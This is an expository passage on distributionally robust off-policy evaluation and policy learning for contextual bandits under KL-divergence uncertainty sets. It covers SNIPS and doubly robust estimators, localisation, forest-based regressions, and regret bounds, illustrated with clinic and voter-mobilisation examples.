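| Robust, $\delta=0.4$ | 0.038 | 0.086 | −0.231 | −0.068 |

The mean hardly changes, but results improve in the cities that did badly. This is the pattern a robust method should produce, and the best real-world evidence in either version of the work.

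However, some of the improvement may come from how the experimenters measured it. An IPS estimate is noisier for actions that were rare in the log. In a city of about average size (1,800 voters), its standard error is roughly 0.034 for a policy that always sends the same letter and 0.015 for a policy that sends none. Both are larger in smaller cities. As the radius grows, the robust trees send fewer letters, so their scores would vary less between cities even if their true values varied just as much. The results can't separate this effect from a real gain.

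At $\delta=0.4$ the learned tree sends almost no letters. Blanchet and colleagues explain that sending nothing has the least variable reward. About 70% of people who received no letter did not vote. Because this share exceeds $e^{-0.4}\approx0.67$, the ball contains an environment in which nobody votes, and the worst-case value of sending nothing is exactly −0.30, its artificial cost. The strongest letter has a worst-case value of about −0.36 for almost the same reason. At this radius the ranking of the actions depends mostly on the costs that the experimenters made up and very little on how voters respond.

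### When every reward is 0 or 1

Many logged rewards have only two values, such as recovery or no recovery, click or no click. In this case the joint KL ball has a serious limitation, which follows from the formula although Si and colleagues do not discuss it. If a deterministic policy succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]=1-p\,\big(1-e^{-1/\alpha}\big).$$

The contexts have dropped out of the formula, so the worst-case value depends only on $p$. A higher $p$ makes the expectation smaller and the lower bound larger at every $\alpha$. Whenever worst-case values are above zero, they therefore rank policies in the same order as ordinary values. The same algebra applies to the estimates, so the robust learner picks the same policy as a learner that maximises the ordinary SNIPS estimate.

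Related results are older. Hu and Hong showed that the decision that minimises the probability of a bad event also minimises its worst-case probability over a KL ball. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the equivalent for classifiers and all $f$-divergences. When the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, provided the worst-case rate is below 1. Zhai and colleagues extended this to CVaR, where the worst-case error rate is the ordinary one divided by $\tau$, capped at 1.

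The clinic shows what this means in practice:

| Policy | Value at the original clinic | Worst-case value, $\delta=0.1$ | Value at the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only group A | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Treat everyone | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

If a rule forbids the clinic to treat by group, the robust learner learns to treat everyone, as the ordinary learner does, and this policy does worse at the branch than treating no one. A larger radius doesn't help, even one that includes the branch, because the ball also contains environments in which untreated patients recover less often for no stated reason. These environments lower the worst-case value of treating no one just as effectively as a larger share of group B lowers that of treating everyone, even though the recovery of untreated patients doesn't depend on the mix of groups.

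Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the two-valued loss and to the ball containing too many kinds of distributions, and propose adding assumptions about how the environment can change. In the clinic example, a set that allows only the mix of patients to change would reverse the ranking once it was large enough to include the branch. The voting experiment does not have this problem because the costs give different actions different rewards.

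Randomisation may also avoid this problem. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on each case. Any one of them has an error rate of 1 over its worst 10% of cases, but a classifier that picks one of the five at random each time has a worst-10% error rate of 0.2. The random choice spreads the errors over more cases, so no group of cases is misclassified every time.

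This is harder to exploit for policies. Suppose two treatments each succeed independently with probability 0.8, and the clinic chooses between them by tossing a coin. At $\delta=0.1$, the coin toss raises the worst-case value from 0.605 to about 0.665. But if the same patients respond to both treatments, there is no gain. The clinic can't tell from its records which is true, because they never contain both outcomes for the same patient. The SNIPS-based estimator gives 0.605 in either case because it averages $\exp(-Y/\alpha)$ over the policy's random choices, which amounts to letting the worst environment influence the coin toss.

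### Rare successes and unseen outcomes

The method also fails, for a different reason, when success rates are low. With 0/1 rewards and success rate $p$, the worst-case value is zero whenever $\delta\ge-\log(1-p)$, because the ball then contains an environment with no successes. For an advertisement with a click rate of 0.5%, this threshold is about 0.005. For any larger $\delta$, every policy with a click rate of 0.5% or less has a worst-case value of zero, so the method can't tell which of these policies is better.

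This is hard to avoid by choosing a smaller radius, because a radius large enough to cover ordinary changes in the audience also includes environments where nobody clicks. If a group's share of visitors rises from 20% to 30%, that change alone has a divergence of 0.028, more than five times the threshold. Halving the click rate has a divergence of only 0.0008.

In another respect, the ball is too small. The divergence is infinite if the new environment gives positive probability to something that had zero probability in training. A ball of any radius therefore excludes environments with a kind of patient who never came to the original clinic, or a side effect that never occurred there. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) raises this objection to KL and adds that KL ignores geometry. A density ratio doesn't reflect whether a reward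 of 0.70 became 0.69 or 0. Optimal transport distances measure how far probability has to move, so sets based on them can include new values.

A finite sample excludes even more outcomes, since the estimator can reweight only the outcomes in the log. Suppose a treatment causes a severe reaction in one patient out of 1,000. The clinic's 1,000 records include about 440 treated patients, and there is a 64% chance that none of them had the reaction. If none did, the estimated worst case for treating everyone contains no severe reactions, whatever radius the analyst chooses.

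## Estimating the worst-case value when the logging probabilities are unknown

The SNIPS-based estimator of the worst-case value needs known propensities. They are known when a website randomises its advertisements, but when doctors choose treatments by habit and judgement, the analyst has to estimate the propensities from the hospital's records. For this second case, Kallus and colleagues built the first doubly robust estimator of the worst-case value over a KL ball.

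### What slow propensity estimates do to SNIPS

Fix a value of $\alpha$ and write $f_0(x,a;\alpha)=E[\exp(-Y/\alpha)\mid X=x,A=a]$ for the mean transformed reward in a given context under a given action. Let $\rho=\pi_0/\hat\pi_0$ be the ratio of the true to the estimated propensity, as before. In large samples, SNIPS with estimated propensities doesn't converge to $E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$ but to

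$$\frac{E\big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\rho(X,a)\,f_0(X,a;\alpha)\big]}{E\big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,\rho(X,a)\big]}.$$

A propensity error that is the same everywhere cancels in this ratio, but an error that is larger for patients who respond badly changes the ratio in proportion to the error's size.

Suppose the clinic's analyst estimates group B's chance of treatment at 0.25 instead of 0.20. For the policy of treating everyone with $\delta=0.1$, the SNIPS estimate converges to 0.395 instead of 0.378. With 10,000 records the standard error is about 0.008, so a 95% confidence interval misses the true worst-case value more than half the time. With more records it misses even more often, because the interval narrows around 0.395.

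The bias disappears as the propensity model improves with more data, but the estimate converges only as fast as the propensities do, as with ordinary IPS. With 10,000 records, an error of order $n^{-1/4}$ is about 0.1, while the sampling noise is of order 0.01.

Weighting by estimated propensities sometimes performs better than this. *Localized Debiased Machine Learning* (Kallus, Mao and Uehara, 2019) describes an estimator of this type for quantiles that reaches the lowest possible variance, but only with one particular propensity model and under strong smoothness assumptions.

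### Why one regression is not enough

For ordinary evaluation, the doubly robust estimator solves this problem by adding a model of the mean reward. It also estimates $E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$ at any fixed $\alpha$, with $f_0$ in place of the mean reward. However, the worst-case value is a maximum over $\alpha$ of an expression containing the logarithm of this mean. The analyst doesn't know the maximizing $\alpha$ in advance, and each $\alpha$ requires its own regression.

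Suppose the clinic scores a full recovery as 1, a partial one as 0.5 and no recovery as 0. One kind of patient always recovers partially, while another is equally likely to recover fully or not at all. Both have a mean score of 0.5. At $\alpha=1.1$, $f_0$ is 0.63 for the first kind and 0.70 for the second. At $\alpha=0.2$, the values are 0.08 and 0.50. A model of the mean score can't distinguish these patients, and a model of $f_0$ fitted at one $\alpha$ doesn't give its value at another.

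If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best $\alpha$ can be anywhere up to $1/\delta$. Trying 100 values of $\alpha$ with five-fold cross-fitting would take 500 regressions. The analyst could instead model the whole distribution of rewards given context and action, but this is much harder than an ordinary regression when there are many context variables.

Rewards of only 0 or 1 are an exception, because $f_0$ then depends only on the mean reward, and one model of that mean works for every $\alpha$. The analyst can even put the ordinary doubly robust estimate of the success rate into the dual formula. The method below is therefore useful mainly for rewards with more than two values, although the numbers from the original clinic example are still convenient for illustrating it.

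### Turning the maximum into equations

Kallus and colleagues begin by replacing the maximum with the condition that holds at its peak. Define

$$W_0(\alpha)=E_{P_0}\big[e^{-R/\alpha}\big],\qquad W_1(\alpha)=E_{P_0}\big[R\,e^{-R/\alpha}\big].$$

The derivative of $W_0$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $W_1/\alpha^2$. Setting the derivative of $-\alpha\log W_0(\alpha)-\alpha\delta$ to zero therefore gives

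$$-\log W_0(\alpha)-\frac{W_1(\alpha)}{\alpha W_0(\alpha)}-\delta=0.$$

This is the earlier condition that the reweighted environment has a divergence of exactly $\delta$. At the solution, the ratio $W_1/W_0$ is the worst-case value. For the policy of treating everyone at the clinic, with $\delta=0.1$, the solution is $\alpha=1.106$, where $W_0=0.643$, $W_1=0.243$ and the ratio is 0.378. Unless the policy's reward is constant, the objective is strictly concave, so the solution is unique.

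The estimator thus has four unknowns, $\alpha$, $W_0$, $W_1$ and $V_\delta$, and four equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
E_{P_0}[e^{-R/\alpha}]-W_0&=0, & -\log W_0-\frac{W_1}{\alpha W_0}-\delta&=0,\\
E_{P_0}[R\,e^{-R/\alpha}]-W_1&=0, & -\alpha\log W_0-\alpha\delta-V_\delta&=0.
\end{aligned}$$

Only the two on the left, called moment equations, involve the unknown environment. Both contain ordinary means, which a doubly robust formula can estimate.

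This form also allows a technique that Kallus, Mao and Uehara developed for quantiles, where the same difficulty arises. To estimate the median outcome under a treatment efficiently, the analyst needs a model of the probability that an outcome falls below the median, but the median is what the analyst is trying to estimate. Their solution, called localisation, is to make a rough first guess at the median and fit the model only at that value.

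### The localised estimator step by step

1. Split the records into $K$ folds. Set one fold aside and fit a propensity model $\hat\pi_0$ on all the others.
2. Divide those other records into two halves. Use the first half to find a first guess $\alpha_{\mathrm{init}}$, for example the $\alpha$ that maximises the SNIPS objective with estimated propensities.
3. Use the second half to fit two regressions at that guess. The first, $\hat f_0$, predicts $\exp(-Y/\alpha_{\mathrm{init}})$ from the context and action, and the second, $\hat f_1$, predicts $Y\exp(-Y/\alpha_{\mathrm{init}})$.
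4. Do the same for every fold, then combine the predictions with the recorded rewards:

$$\hat W_j(\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\hat f_j(X_i,a)+w_i\big(Y_i^{\,j}e^{-Y_i/\alpha}-\hat f_j(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big],\qquad j=0,1.$$

5. Put $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_1$ into the optimality condition, solve it for $\hat\alpha$, and compute $\hat V_\delta=-\hat\alpha\log\hat W_0(\hat\alpha)-\hat\alpha\delta$.

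With 1,000 records and five folds, each propensity model is fitted on 800 records, each first guess on 400 of those, and each regression on the other 400. The outer split is ordinary cross-fitting. The inner split keeps the first guess independent of the regression data, so the quantity each regression predicts doesn't depend on the records used to fit it.

In the last step, only the recorded rewards are transformed again as $\alpha$ varies. The regressions stay as they were fitted for $\alpha_{\mathrm{init}}$, even if the final $\hat\alpha$ is different. If the propensities are right, the two terms containing $\hat f_j$ cancel on average, whatever function $\hat f_j$ is, so a poor first guess only makes the estimate less precise. At the clinic, with known propensities, a first guess of 1.5 instead of 1.106 raises the variance of the estimated value by less than 3%.

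The last step is a search for a single number, $\alpha$. Kallus and colleagues start Newton's method from the average of the $K$ first guesses and move $\alpha$ back to the nearest allowed value whenever a step leaves the range from 0 to $1/\delta$. They also tried solving all four equations at once and got essentially the same answers with 1,024 or more records. With five folds, the whole procedure requires fitting five propensity models and ten regressions, plus any models used for the first guesses.

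The doubly robust moment equations are Neyman orthogonal, which means that small errors in the propensities and regressions have no first-order effect on the equations' expected values. If both errors are of size $\varepsilon$, the expected values shift by order $\varepsilon^2$. Without the second regression, the equation for $W_1$ would not be orthogonal, and a propensity error would have a first-order effect on $\hat W_1$ and, through it, on $\hat\alpha$.

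As an example of the cancellation, suppose the logging policy takes the evaluated policy's action with probability 0.5 in every context, the analyst estimates this probability as 0.4, and $\hat f_0$ is too high by 0.05 everywhere. The regression term then overestimates $W_0$ by 0.05. The correction term subtracts 0.0625, because the average residual is $-0.05$ and the weights are too large by a factor of $0.5/0.4=1.25$. The remaining bias is $-0.0125$, a quarter the size of the regression's error. If both errors were half as large (a propensity estimate of 0.45 and a regression error of 0.025), the bias would be about $-0.003$.

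An error in $W_0$ changes the worst-case value by about $-\alpha/W_0$ times that error. At the clinic's values of $\alpha$ and $W_0$, this factor is $-1.72$, so a bias of $-0.0125$ in $W_0$ makes the estimated value too high by about 0.02. Normalising the weights would remove this bias because the propensity error is the same everywhere, but it wouldn't remove the bias from a propensity error that differs between groups.

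### How accurate the models must be

Let $r_\pi$, $r_f$ and $r_\alpha$ be the root-mean-square error of the propensity model, the larger of the two regression errors and the error of the first guess. The main assumption of Kallus and colleagues is that

$$r_\pi\,(r_f+r_\alpha)\ \text{ shrinks faster than }\ n^{-1/2}.$$

The error $r_\alpha$ appears beside $r_f$ because even a perfect regression fitted at the wrong $\alpha$ differs slightly from the regression at the correct $\alpha$. The condition holds if each of the three errors falls a little faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

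A product condition lets accurate regressions make up for poor propensities, but only partly if the initial estimate of $\alpha$ comes from SNIPS. That estimate inherits the propensity error, so $r_\alpha$ is of the same order as $r_\pi$ and the condition includes $r_\pi^2$. The propensity model must then converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, however good the regressions are. For example, if $r_\pi=n^{-1/5}$ and $r_f=n^{-2/5}$, their product $n^{-3/5}$ is smaller than the required $n^{-1/2}$, but $r_\pi^2=n^{-2/5}$ is not.

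One remedy is to run the estimator again with the first run's $\hat\alpha$ as the new first guess. In this example, the error of the guess falls from $n^{-1/5}$ to $n^{-2/5}$, and the condition holds. But with five folds, the inner split leaves the first run only 40% of the records, and each further repetition takes 40% of what remains. Kallus, Mao and Uehara also suggest basing the first guess on a model of the whole outcome distribution. This brings back the harder modelling problem, but the answer only needs to be rough.

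### What the efficiency theorem provides

Kallus and colleagues prove that, under the product-rate condition, the estimator behaves in large samples as if the analyst had known the true propensities and regressions. Its error multiplied by $\sqrt n$ approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and the lowest variance that any regular estimator can have, a property called semiparametric efficiency. Regular estimators are those whose large-sample behavior doesn't change abruptly when the data distribution changes slightly.

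For the worst-case value of a deterministic policy, the variance works out as

$$\sigma^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{W_0^2}\left\{E\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{-R/\alpha}\mid X)}{\pi_0(\pi(X)\mid X)}\right]+E\Big[\big(f_0(X,\pi(X);\alpha)-W_0\big)^2\Big]\right\}.$$

The first term of the variance is the noise within each context, which affects any estimator. The second comes from differences between contexts. The variance of SNIPS with known propensities has the same formula, except that the second term is also divided by the propensity, which makes that term larger. The doubly robust estimator therefore has a lower variance than SNIPS even when the analyst knows the propensities, unless the context doesn't help predict how the policy will do.

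At the clinic, the variance for treating everyone is 0.56, compared with 0.70 for SNIPS with known propensities, so SNIPS would need about 25% more records for the same precision. The gain would be larger if groups differed more or if the doctors had rarely treated some of them.

The second regression helps to find $\alpha$ but doesn't appear in the formula. Near a maximum, a small error in $\alpha$ hardly changes the value.

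The theorem also justifies a confidence interval. The analyst calculates how much each record moves the estimate, averages the squares of these amounts to get $\hat\sigma^2$, and reports $\hat V_\delta\pm1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. Kallus, Mao and Uehara prove that intervals of this type have the right coverage in large samples. With 1,000 records from the clinic, the interval would typically be about $0.378\pm0.046$. It accounts for sampling error at the chosen $\delta$, but not for the possibility that $\delta$ is too small.

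All of this requires the best $\alpha$ to be above zero. With discrete rewards and a large radius, it can be zero, contrary to a lemma in Kallus and colleagues that says it is always positive under their assumptions. For example, treating no one at the clinic succeeds with probability 0.5, which satisfies their assumptions, but its best $\alpha$ is zero at any radius above $\log2\approx0.69$. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing*, avoid this problem by assuming that the worst-case value is positive.

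### How doubly robust is it?

The ordinary doubly robust estimator converges to the correct value if either of its two models is correct. The localised estimator only partly shares this property because it also depends on the first guess.

When only the propensity model is correct, the regression terms cancel on average, so $\hat W_0$ and $\hat W_1$ have the right means at every $\alpha$ and the estimator converges to the true worst-case value. If the propensities are known exactly, the confidence interval remains valid but is wider than necessary. If the analyst estimates them at a slow rate, the estimate of the worst-case value converges only as fast as the propensity estimates do, because the regression error no longer shrinks to offset the propensity error.

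Now suppose that only the regressions are right. SNIPS with wrong propensities leads to a wrong first guess $\alpha'$, so the regressions are correct at $\alpha'$ but not at the true $\alpha$. The correction term should make up the difference, but its weights are wrong too. What remains in $\hat W_j$ is a bias of

$$E\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,(1-\rho(X,a))\big(f_j(X,a;\alpha')-f_j(X,a;\alpha)\big)\Big],$$

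which doesn't vanish with more data. The estimator is therefore not doubly robust in the classical sense if its first guess uses propensities. A first guess from a correct outcome model would restore the property.

The bias may still be tiny in practice. When the clinic's analyst assumes group B's propensity is 0.25 instead of 0.20, the first guess converges to 1.109 instead of 1.106. With correct regressions, the resulting error in the worst-case value is less than 0.0001, compared with 0.017 for SNIPS.

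| What the analyst gets right | Does the estimate converge to the true worst-case value? | Is the usual confidence interval valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, with errors that satisfy the product condition | Yes | Yes |
| Propensities known exactly, regressions wrong | Yes | Yes, but wider than necessary |
| Propensities estimated slowly, regressions wrong | Yes, but slowly | No |
| Regressions only, first guess from SNIPS | Not in general | No |
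| Regressions only, first guess from a correct outcome model | Yes, but perhaps slowly | Not in general |

Even for simpler quantities, confidence intervals need an extra step to stay valid when only one of the two models is accurate. *Automatic doubly robust inference for linear functionals* (2024) adds isotonic calibration, which adjusts a model's predictions by an increasing function to fit the data better on average. The intervals are then valid if one model is accurate and the other converges arbitrarily slowly or not at all. This result covers linear functionals, such as the mean outcome under a policy, but the worst-case value is not linear.

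Claims of double robustness in this area therefore need checking against the theorems. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, studies a related problem in which only the contexts shift. The paper states that regret shrinks at a rate of about $n^{-1/2}$ whenever either model is consistent, even at a slow rate. But the theorem assumes that both models converge, with errors of order $n^{-\beta}$ and $n^{-\gamma}$, and its regret bound contains the term $n^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$. If one model doesn't converge, this term shrinks only as fast as the other model's error, which is slower than $n^{-1/2}$ for most flexible methods.

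### Other divergences

The same construction works for any smooth $f$-divergence, although the general dual formula has two variables, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$:

$$V_\delta(\pi)=\max_{\alpha\ge0,\,\lambda}\Big\{-\alpha\,E_{P_0}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{-R-\lambda}{\alpha}\Big)\Big]-\alpha\delta-\lambda\Big\},\qquad f^*(z)=\max_{t\ge0}\{zt-f(t)\}.$$

The analyst makes a first guess of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ and fits three regressions at that guess, one for $f^*$ and two for the terms in its derivatives. Kallus and colleagues state that this estimator is also efficient. For KL, the best $\lambda$ has a closed form, and substituting it gives the earlier formula with $\alpha$ alone. Kallus and colleagues expect that version to work better in practice because it has one fewer variable to search over.

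For the Cressie-Read divergences, $\alpha$ can instead be eliminated, leaving only $\eta$. The two regressions then predict $(\eta-Y)_+^{k_*}$ and $(\eta-Y)_+^{k_*-1}$ at a first guess of $\eta$. The method for quantiles already covered CVaR. Its first guess is the quantile $q$ below which the worst fraction of outcomes lies, and its two regressions predict whether $Y$ falls below $q$ and by how much.

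### The evaluation experiment

Kallus and colleagues compared their estimator with SNIPS on simulated data. They drew contexts uniformly from a square and assigned each of five actions a direction, with the directions evenly spaced around a circle. Each action's reward was normally distributed, with a mean that rose as the context moved in that action's direction and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5 that varied by action. The logging policy favored actions with high mean rewards, and the evaluated policy favored them less strongly. Importance weights reached about 11, so overlap was moderate.

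They used radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and ran each setting with 30 random seeds, once with the true propensities and once with propensities estimated by gradient-boosted trees. They also used gradient-boosted trees to estimate $f_0$ and $f_1$. They normalised the weights in their own estimator because this helped in small samples, although the theory doesn't require it.

With enough records, the doubly robust estimator had a lower mean squared error than SNIPS at every radius, whether or not the propensities were known. Its error also fell faster as records were added. From about 10,000 records, it did about as well with estimated propensities as the methods that had the true ones. In a talk on this work, *Doubly Robust Distributional Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Wang puts the reduction in mean squared error at up to tenfold, which corresponds to a typical error about a third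 as large.

SNIPS was steadier than the doubly robust estimator when the sample was small, the propensities were unknown and the radius was large. When only two of these conditions held, the doubly robust estimator did better. Sample splitting probably contributes to its instability, since each outcome regression is fitted to only 40% of the records. A larger radius also means a smaller $\alpha$, so $\exp(-Y/\alpha)$ depends mostly on a few very low rewards and is harder to predict. SNIPS always gives a weighted average of observed values of $\exp(-Y/\alpha)$, but the doubly robust correction can push $\hat W_0$ outside their range, even below zero, where its logarithm is undefined.

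Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they extended the estimator to prices, which can take any value in a range. A logged price almost never equals the price a new policy would set, so they gave weight to records with nearby prices. In their simulations, with three context variables and 20 random seeds, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than weighting in large samples but could be less stable with fewer than 1,000 records.

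Both experiments favor the method by using only two or three context variables, few enough for standard software to learn the propensities and regressions well from a few thousand records. Neither simulation tests the method's main purpose, which is to handle logging policies that depend on many variables in unknown ways.

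## Learning a robust policy when the logging probabilities are unknown

The localised estimator needs an initial guess at the best $\alpha$ for the policy it evaluates, but a learner compares many policies, each with its own best $\alpha$. For a policy whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best $\alpha$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\delta}$. At $\delta=0.1$, the best $\alpha$ is 0.22 when $\sigma=0.1$ and 1.12 when $\sigma=0.5$.

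A regression fitted at 1.12 is a poor substitute for one fitted at 0.22. When the propensities are estimated, using the wrong one leaves a bias proportional to the propensity error. A learner that used one first guess for all policies would therefore converge only at the slow rate of weighting by estimated propensities.

Repeating the localisation for each policy is practical only if there are few policies. With five folds, the clinic's four policies would need 40 regressions. But with ten yes/no variables and two actions, there are nearly 13,000 decision trees of depth 2, which would need about 130,000 regressions. Policies with the same best $\alpha$ can share regressions, so the learner needs a regression for every $\alpha$ up to $1/\delta$. Kallus and colleagues call this a continuum of regressions.

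Ordinary doubly robust learning is much simpler. Zhou and colleagues fit one reward regression per action in each fold and compute a score for every record and action. These scores stay fixed during the policy search, and a policy's estimated value is the average score of the actions it would take.

### One forest for every alpha

Kallus and colleagues obtain all the regressions from a single random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to predict the reward from the context and action. Each tree sorts the logged records into groups called leaves. To make a prediction for context $x$ and action $a$, the forest gives record $j$ a similarity weight $\omega_j(x,a)$ that depends on how often the record shares a leaf with $(x,a)$. In the explicit formula of Xu and colleagues, each tree divides a total weight of 1 equally among the records in the leaf containing $(x,a)$, and the forest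 averages these weights over the trees.

The weighted records approximate the whole distribution of rewards for that context and action, so they also give the mean of any transformed reward:

$$\hat f_0(x,a;\alpha)=\sum_j\omega_j(x,a)\,e^{-Y_j/\alpha}.$$

The clinic in the earlier example scores full, partial and no recovery as 1, 0.5 and 0. It wants to predict a new patient's outcome under treatment, using four treated patients from the records and a forest of two trees. The first tree puts the new patient in a leaf with patients 1 and 2, and the second in a leaf with all four.

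| Logged patient | Score | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The forest predicts a full recovery with probability 3/8, a partial one with probability 1/2 and none with probability 1/8. At $\alpha=1.1$ this gives

$$\hat f_0=\tfrac38e^{-1/1.1}+\tfrac12e^{-0.5/1.1}+\tfrac18\approx0.59,$$

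and at $\alpha=0.2$ the same weights give 0.17. Nothing has to be fitted again. But about three quarters of the second figure comes from patient 4 alone, which is why predictions at small $\alpha$ are noisier.

The weights also have a weakness that comes from how the trees choose splits. An ordinary regression forest splits cases by their mean rewards, so it does not systematically separate patients who always recover partially from those who are equally likely to recover fully or not at all, who have the same mean score. At $\alpha=0.2$, a leaf that mixes the two groups equally gives 0.29 for both, instead of 0.08 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Distributional random forests, one of the alternatives that Kallus and colleagues list, choose splits by comparing whole distributions and should handle this case better.

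### The learning algorithm

The learner puts these predictions into a doubly robust estimate of $E_{P_0}[\exp(-R/\alpha)]$:

$$\hat W(\pi,\alpha)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_i)\hat f_0(X_i,a;\alpha)+w_i\big(e^{-Y_i/\alpha}-\hat f_0(X_i,A_i;\alpha)\big)\Big].$$

It then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the records into $K$ folds. For each fold, fit a propensity model and a forest on the other folds.
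2. Choose a starting policy.
3. Keep the policy fixed and find the $\alpha$ that maximises $-\alpha\log\hat W(\pi,\alpha)-\alpha\delta$.
4. Keep $\alpha$ fixed and adjust the policy to make $\hat W(\pi,\alpha)$ smaller, for example by a few gradient steps.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Unlike the localised estimator, the learner recomputes $\hat f_0$ whenever $\alpha$ changes, so it does not need the second regression $\hat f_1$ or an inner split of the data. With five folds, each forest therefore uses 80% of the records instead of 40%.

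Like the SNIPS-based learner, this one can stop at a local maximum. For shallow trees, a grid search over $\alpha$ would avoid this, although Kallus and colleagues don't pursue it. At a fixed $\alpha$, step 4 is an ordinary doubly robust learning problem, for which Zhou and colleagues have an algorithm that finds the best tree exactly. Running that algorithm at each $\alpha$ in the grid and keeping the best result would find the overall maximum, up to the spacing of the grid.

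The forest weights also prevent the failure that makes unnormalised IPS estimates infinite as $\alpha$ grows. The weights behind each prediction sum to 1, so the total weights of the two parts of the correction term cancel. $\hat W$ is therefore a weighted sum of the logged values of $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ whose weights sum to exactly 1.

However, some of these weights can be negative. At the original clinic, with 0/1 rewards and $\alpha=1.106$, a treated group B patient who recovered contributes $0.88+5\times(0.40-0.88)\approx-1.5$ to the sum for treating everyone, although $e^{-R/\alpha}$ always lies between 0.40 and 1. As with the localised estimator, a few such records in a small sample can push $\hat W$ below zero, or close enough to zero to make the estimated worst-case value far too high. A learner that minimises $\hat W$ will favour policies for which this happens. Xu and colleagues normalise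 the propensity weights in their learner, which should make the problem rarer.

With 0/1 rewards the continuum is unnecessary. Since $e^{-Y/\alpha}=1-Y(1-e^{-1/\alpha})$, the formula for $\hat W$ reduces to

$$\hat W(\pi,\alpha)=1-\big(1-e^{-1/\alpha}\big)\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi),$$

where $\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}$ is the ordinary doubly robust estimate with the forest's predicted success rates. As long as the estimated worst-case values are above zero, the robust learner chooses the same policy as the ordinary one. This is the doubly robust version of the equivalence shown earlier for SNIPS.

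### The regret bound

Write $\bar\alpha=1/\delta$ for the largest possible value of the best $\alpha$, and $\underline\alpha$ for the smallest best $\alpha$ of any policy in the class. For discrete rewards, Kallus and colleagues prove that in large enough samples the worst-case-value regret is, with probability at least $1-6\varepsilon$, at most

$$\frac{2112\,\bar\alpha\sqrt K}{b\,\eta\sqrt n}\Big(\kappa+\frac{\bar\alpha}{\underline\alpha^2}+\sqrt{\log(K/\varepsilon)}\Big)+\frac{4\bar\alpha}{b\,\eta^2}\,r_\pi\,r_f.$$

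As before, $\eta$ is the smallest propensity and $b$ is the smallest probability of any possible reward. For continuous rewards, $b$ is instead a lower bound on the density, and $b\min(\underline\alpha,1)/2$ takes its place.

The entropy integral $\kappa$ measures how many substantially different policies the class contains. Let $N(t^2)$ be the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class disagrees with one of them on at most a fraction $t^2$ of cases. Then

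$$\kappa=\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(t^2)}\,dt.$$

Almost every patient gets the same treatment from a tree that splits at age 60 as from one that splits at 60.1, so the two trees hardly count as different. Zhou and colleagues show that for trees of a fixed depth, $\log N(t^2)$ grows only in proportion to $\log(1/t)$. So $\kappa$ is finite even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds.

The overlap bound $\eta$ applies to every action in every context, including actions that no sensible policy would choose. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) argues, for a different kind of uncertainty set, that the logged data should only need to cover the actions of an optimal robust policy.

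The theorem requires $\underline\alpha$ to be above zero, which rules out classes containing a policy whose worst-case value is its lowest possible reward. The bound also becomes very large if the class includes a nearly riskless policy, because the best $\alpha$ for that policy is close to zero, even though such a policy is the easiest to evaluate.

In the last term, $r_\pi$ is the root-mean-square error of the propensity model, and $r_f$ is the root mean square, over contexts and actions, of the largest error of $\hat f_0$ for any $\alpha$ between $\underline\alpha$ and $\bar\alpha$. If both $r_\pi$ and $r_f$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, their product is negligible and the regret falls at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. The SNIPS-based learner reaches that rate only when the propensities are known or easy to estimate.

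### Errors over all policies and environments at once

The proof starts from the fact that the learned policy has the highest estimated worst-case value in the class. Its regret is therefore at most twice the largest estimation error for any policy. For a single policy, the estimate is itself a maximum over $\alpha$, and its error satisfies

$$|\hat V_\delta(\pi)-V_\delta(\pi)|\le\max_\alpha\,\alpha\left|\log\frac{\hat W(\pi,\alpha)}{W(\pi,\alpha)}\right|,$$

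where $W$ is the true expectation and $\alpha$ ranges from $\underline\alpha$ to $\bar\alpha$. If $\hat W$ is far too low at just one $\alpha$, a bad policy can look good. So $\hat W$ has to be accurate for every policy and every $\alpha$ at the same time. Each $\alpha$ corresponds to one exponentially tilted environment, which is why Kallus and colleagues describe their result as uniform over adversarial environments as well as policies. In ordinary learning there is only one environment.

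The extra requirement is easy to meet because $e^{-Y/\alpha}$ changes slowly with $\alpha$. For rewards between 0 and 1, its slope in $\alpha$ is at most $1/\underline\alpha^2$. The same bound holds for the forest's predictions, which are weighted averages of such functions. Controlling the error on a fine grid of $\alpha$ values therefore also controls it between grid points. If the forest's error at each $\alpha$ shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, the largest error over all $\alpha$ shrinks at the same rate.

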